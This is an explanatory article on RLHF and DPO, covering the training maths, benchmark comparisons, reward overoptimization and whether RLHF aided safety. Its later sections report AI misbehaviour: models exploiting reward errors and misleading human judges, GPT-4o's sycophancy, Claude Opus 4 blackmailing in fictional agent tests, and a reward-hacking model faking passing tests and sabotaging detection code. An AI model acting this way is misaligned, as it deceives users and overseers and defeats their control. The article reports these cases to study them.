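For example, suppose β = 0.1. At the start of training the policy and the starting model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen reply is 50%, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen reply and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is now about 7 times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen reply, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin between the two replies is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which raises the predicted probability to 62% and lowers the loss to 0.474.

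Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is weighted more heavily when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the example the weight is 0.38, but it would be 0.62 if the log-ratios were swapped. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The loss measures only the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even while the chosen reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's likelihood drops faster. Some later researchers have added a term that directly rewards the model for making the chosen reply more likely.

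### How DPO performed

The researchers first tested DPO on writing positive film reviews, a task where they knew the true reward because a sentiment classifier defined it. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the starting model, even when PPO could use the classifier's own scores. DPO's advantage therefore came from optimizing the shared objective better, not from PPO having a poor reward model.

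The summarization test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, along with Reddit posts and the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time, judged the summaries against ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. PPO's results dropped much more than DPO's when the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

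A language model's judgment is weak evidence on its own, so the researchers also asked people to compare the two methods. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. When asked simply which summary was better, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. But with that question GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers also asked it which summary was more concise. It then agreed with people about as often (67%), and its overall win rates were closer to theirs.

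For dialogue, the team used a model of 2.8 billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has about 170,000 conversations. They tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data but could not get it to do better than a base model without that training. So they instead compared DPO with drawing 128 responses from a supervised model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

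These tests were good evidence for DPO as a way to train small models with less computation. They did not show that it would beat a well-tuned PPO on a large assistant, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work. The experiments also relied on OpenAI and Anthropic's data as well as their general method, because both tests on real human preferences used comparisons that those companies had collected and released.

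### What DPO gives up

DPO keeps the human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula and the KL-penalized objective. The policy can learn any fault in the judgements, such as a bias toward long answers, just as it would through a reward model.

In its original form, DPO loses the benefit of fresh samples, because the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs and its own new responses are never judged. A lack of fresh judgements had also spoiled some of the Pong runs in 2017. DPO needs a labelled pair for every prompt, while PPO can also train on prompts without labels, as it did with 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that a separate reward model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce or when the preference formula fits people's choices badly.

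Developers can add fresh samples back by having the policy write new responses during training, using a reward model to pick the best and worst, and applying the DPO loss to that pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, tested how much this helps in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in several ways. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model, online DPO used responses from the latest policy, and an intermediate version used responses from a copy of the policy that was updated only every few steps.

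The team compared these with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that has no value function. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and their advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.

The researchers ran the comparison separately on mathematics and on ordinary chat requests. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge the chat results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

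| Training method | Math500 problems solved | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, responses refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Fresh responses made a large difference, but the choice between online DPO and GRPO made little. This suggests that the original DPO's weakness is mainly its fixed data, not its loss. The experiment tested one fairly small model and did not include PPO, though Lanchantin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which offline DPO performed worse than PPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes improvements to offline methods, also acknowledges that online training may often give better results.

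Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gives a different explanation. When developers repeat DPO in rounds, they usually add a separate preference model to label the new responses, and in Zhang's experiments that model appeared to be a key source of the improvement. The added model may well matter when the alternative is training directly on human labels. But it cannot explain the gap in the Meta team's experiment, where the same reward model or answer checker judged the responses in both the offline and online runs.

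Online DPO also simplifies training less than the original DPO does. It again requires a reward model and text generation during training, which bring back the risk of overoptimization. In the chat experiments, responses grew longer as training went on because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The efficiency gains are smaller than the original's, but each update still needs only two responses per prompt, and refreshing the responses every few steps lets developers generate many of them in parallel.

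### Checkable answers and recent disclosures

The mathematics experiment used a program instead of human preferences. The program compared the model's final answer with a known correct one, treating 2/4 and 0.5 as equal, and marked it right or wrong. Developers call this a verifiable reward, and it can replace the reward model wherever a program can check the answer. For DPO, the team paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

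It does not replace human judgement elsewhere. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its AlpacaEval win rate rose only slightly, from 32.0% to 36.2%. Training only on chat cut the share of Math500 problems solved from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on both together scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

Google's recent model documents describe a similar mixture of data. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data and says that Google also used new reinforcement learning techniques with problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Programs can often check answers in these subjects, but the card does not say whether Google checked them that way. The later *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human preference data. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that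 studies large AI models, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed" because Google gives examples without making clear whether the list is complete.

Anthropic still pays people to compare responses. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It says post-training aims to produce an assistant that behaves according to the values in Claude's constitution, but its account of the training process does not mention PPO, DPO or any other algorithm. The June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 uses almost the same words, and *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists those models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

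For the June card, Anthropic measured how aware the model was of being graded in coding environments during training, and the September card has a section on cheating and lying in reinforcement learning environments. So Anthropic still uses reinforcement learning on graded tasks, alongside human preferences, to train Claude.

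## How well human feedback aligns models

RLHF trains a model to give answers people prefer, and InstructGPT's results showed that people usually do prefer them. Alignment requires more, because an aligned model pursues what its developers and users actually want, even when nobody can check its answer or the situation is unlike its training. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, concluded that RLHF and related methods have succeeded in producing models that "appear helpful, harmless, and honest" in many standard interactions. But researchers who test for particular weaknesses still find flattery, cheating and other failures.

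### Errors in the reward model

A policy can earn a high score by being good or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. To tell these apart, Bai and colleagues fitted two reward models to separate halves of their data and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores for the policy agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Because the same pool of workers had supplied both halves of the data, the two models could also share errors, which this test would not detect.

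Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in more detail at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimized against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the responses had really improved.

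At first they had, but with further optimization the true score levelled off and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true improvement R followed two simple formulas:

- For picking the best of n responses, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how quickly responses improve at first, and β sets how strongly additional optimization reduces that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of about 150 responses improves the true score by 1.0, but picking the best of about 22,000 improves it by only 0.75. The researchers fitted the first formula on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

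Gao and colleagues thought the fall happened mainly because optimization produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps favoring length well past the point where it helps. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the true score plus ordinary noise, picking high scores would partly mean picking lucky errors, so the true score would rise less than the reward model's score, but it would not fall.

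Larger reward models and more comparisons both limited the damage in these experiments, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The KL penalty, a standard part of the method, was less useful. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the small reward model's score but not the true score, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

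Fresh comparisons should help more. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional improvement of βd log k. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4βd. The researchers derived this prediction under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, but it fits Anthropic's experience with weekly retraining.

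DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fit these results well. Correcting for response length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

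More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A developer should therefore let K grow in line with log M, since a lower limit wastes data and a higher one invites overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data would bring about 40% more improvement if the two were strictly proportional.

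Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. The square-root formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best score as the amount of data changed. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well without the square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. They did not test human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

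### Errors by the human judges

All these experiments treat the judge as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that real labelers add another error, because they sometimes choose a response that only looks like what they want. In an early case, OpenAI's 2019 summarizer copied text from its source and seems to have passed labelers' quick check for accuracy.

In the 2024 study *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions, or its computer programs, were correct. Ordinary RLHF made the models more convincing but not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

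The researchers then used a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the reward didn't encourage better explanations, so they were often unconvincing and people marked themselves unsure. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers. It also shows that approval can be a poor measure of correctness. The models are now old, and people with more time would probably have caught more errors.

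A much larger failure followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

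The model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. Human feedback was part of the problem, but OpenAI also says the older reward signal had been preventing sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the users' ratings contributed.

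Other evidence also suggests that sycophancy is not a fixed side effect of RLHF. Ulurmak and Kurban report that it varies with the task, the preference data and the training setup. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models are sycophantic before RLHF, and that RLHF had not cured this and sometimes made it worse. They considered it unclear how much sycophancy RLHF causes.

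One response to fallible judges is to give them help from AI. In a 2022 OpenAI project cited by Casper and colleagues, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. People in that project found about 50% more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code, and reviewers who used it usually wrote better reviews than those working alone. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, though this happened less often when a person worked with it. This kind of help works best when flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm, and less well when the person cannot tell whether a criticism is right.

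### From chat to agents

Even accurate judgements cover only the situations that people have judged. For example, alignment training based on chats did not stop Claude Opus 4 from resorting to blackmail when it was tested as an agent in fictional scenarios.

An Anthropic experiment published in November 2025 shows more directly how a model can behave well in chat but badly elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those tricks worked. One trick was to end a program early so that the tests appeared to pass. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

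The researchers then applied standard RLHF using chat-like prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. The original problem came from automated tests that had rewarded the cheating, not from human feedback. But human feedback corrected the model's behavior only in settings similar to the training prompts, which could make the model look safer than it was.

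Using a wider range of situations in RLHF helped, as did preventing the cheating. A less obvious remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that environment. The model still cheated but no longer became misaligned more broadly. The researchers designed the experiment to make cheating unusually likely, so its rates do not apply to ordinary training.

The distinction between human feedback and automated rewards matters for newer models too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on frontier models that exploited visible tests or the scoring system instead of completing their tasks. These cases show that optimizing a flawed measure is risky, but they are not evidence that human judgements are worse than other measures. Checkable rewards avoid the biases of human raters but have their own loopholes.

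### Whose preferences the model learns

How a model trained on human feedback behaves depends on who judges its answers, even if it learns their preferences perfectly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Customers also influenced the result, because most of the prompts came from their requests.

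The labelers did not represent the general public. Casper and colleagues note that about half of OpenAI's labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, while 68% of those Anthropic hired were white. OpenAI had also selected labelers partly for how well they agreed with its researchers, which improves consistency but can exclude reasonable disagreement. Studies from 2023 found that ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after RLHF, though Casper and colleagues considered the exact cause unclear.

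Recruiting a more representative group of labelers would help, but the training method can still turn a divided opinion into a nearly uniform answer. Suppose that 60% of labelers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A reward model that fits their choices scores A about 0.4 points higher than B. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty's β is 0.1, a model trained to the optimum gives A about 98% of the time.

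Written principles, like those in Claude's constitution, let people see and dispute some of these choices, but leave open the question of who should make them. Anthropic still decides what goes into its constitution, just as OpenAI decided what went into its labelers' instructions.

### Which problems RLHF can fix

Casper and colleagues divided RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method.

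"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes both careless mistakes by labelers and missing information as tractable problems. Labelers get tired, and those paid per example have a reason to hurry, but a company can change their pay, workload and training. In an example of missing information from OpenAI's early work, people judged a robot hand from a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Another camera angle might have shown that it wasn't holding the object.

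One fundamental problem the researchers identified with RLHF is that people cannot judge very difficult work, even with complete information and plenty of time. Another is that people can be misled, so a model trained for approval has an incentive to mislead them whenever that works. Better practice can reduce both problems, but the researchers argued that developers also need safeguards outside RLHF.

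*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft". For example, if a person judges a response with help from an AI critic, the reward model still learns from human judgements, so this is still RLHF on the usual definition. A problem that looks fundamental for an unaided person may therefore be partly fixable within RLHF. How much this can help is uncertain, because someone must also judge whether the critic is trustworthy.

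### Whether the work made AI safer

RLHF made AI systems more useful as well as better behaved, which led to a dispute over whether inventing it was good for safety. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, defended it in 2023, arguing that researchers needed to build a simple solution before they could study its failures and make progress on harder problems. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

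More ambitious alignment proposals use the same components as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides of a difficult question to help a person judge it, and developers still have to train the systems on that person's decisions. Christiano did not count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment. He wanted further work to address important failures, such as a model appearing to know the truth but not telling the user.

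Critics replied that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. One argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft and attracted roughly $10 billion of additional investment in AI. On this view, the technique sped up dangerous capabilities more than it helped researchers control them.

Christiano disagreed, attributing ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational format, ease of access and several years of progress that the public had not noticed. He thought that supervised training on good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He also thought that avoiding RLHF might have hidden how capable the models were, leading to a more sudden rush later.

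The InstructGPT results partly support the critics' technical point, since labelers clearly preferred the full method to supervised training alone. But that comparison doesn't measure how many people would have used a slightly worse ChatGPT. The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively toward users in early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF. However, people could only guess how it was trained, and others in the discussion blamed poor data.

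It is also hard to tell whether other companies would have developed RLHF independently. DeepMind published Sparrow before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so OpenAI was not the only large laboratory with a working system. But people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI co-wrote the papers on both Sparrow and Anthropic's first assistant. The method would therefore probably have spread without ChatGPT, but it might not have appeared as soon without OpenAI's earlier research.

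Christiano and the critic disagreed less about how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI than readers might expect from their arguments. Christiano guessed that it brought forward the arrival of very powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both figures are rough personal estimates for the whole product, not just RLHF.

Nielsen (2025) extends the objection beyond RLHF, arguing in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Nielsen sees the fundamental danger as the power that superintelligent AI would give people and the dangerous technologies it would make easier to create, whether or not the AI escapes control. A model that follows its user's wishes could add to that danger if the user wants to cause harm.
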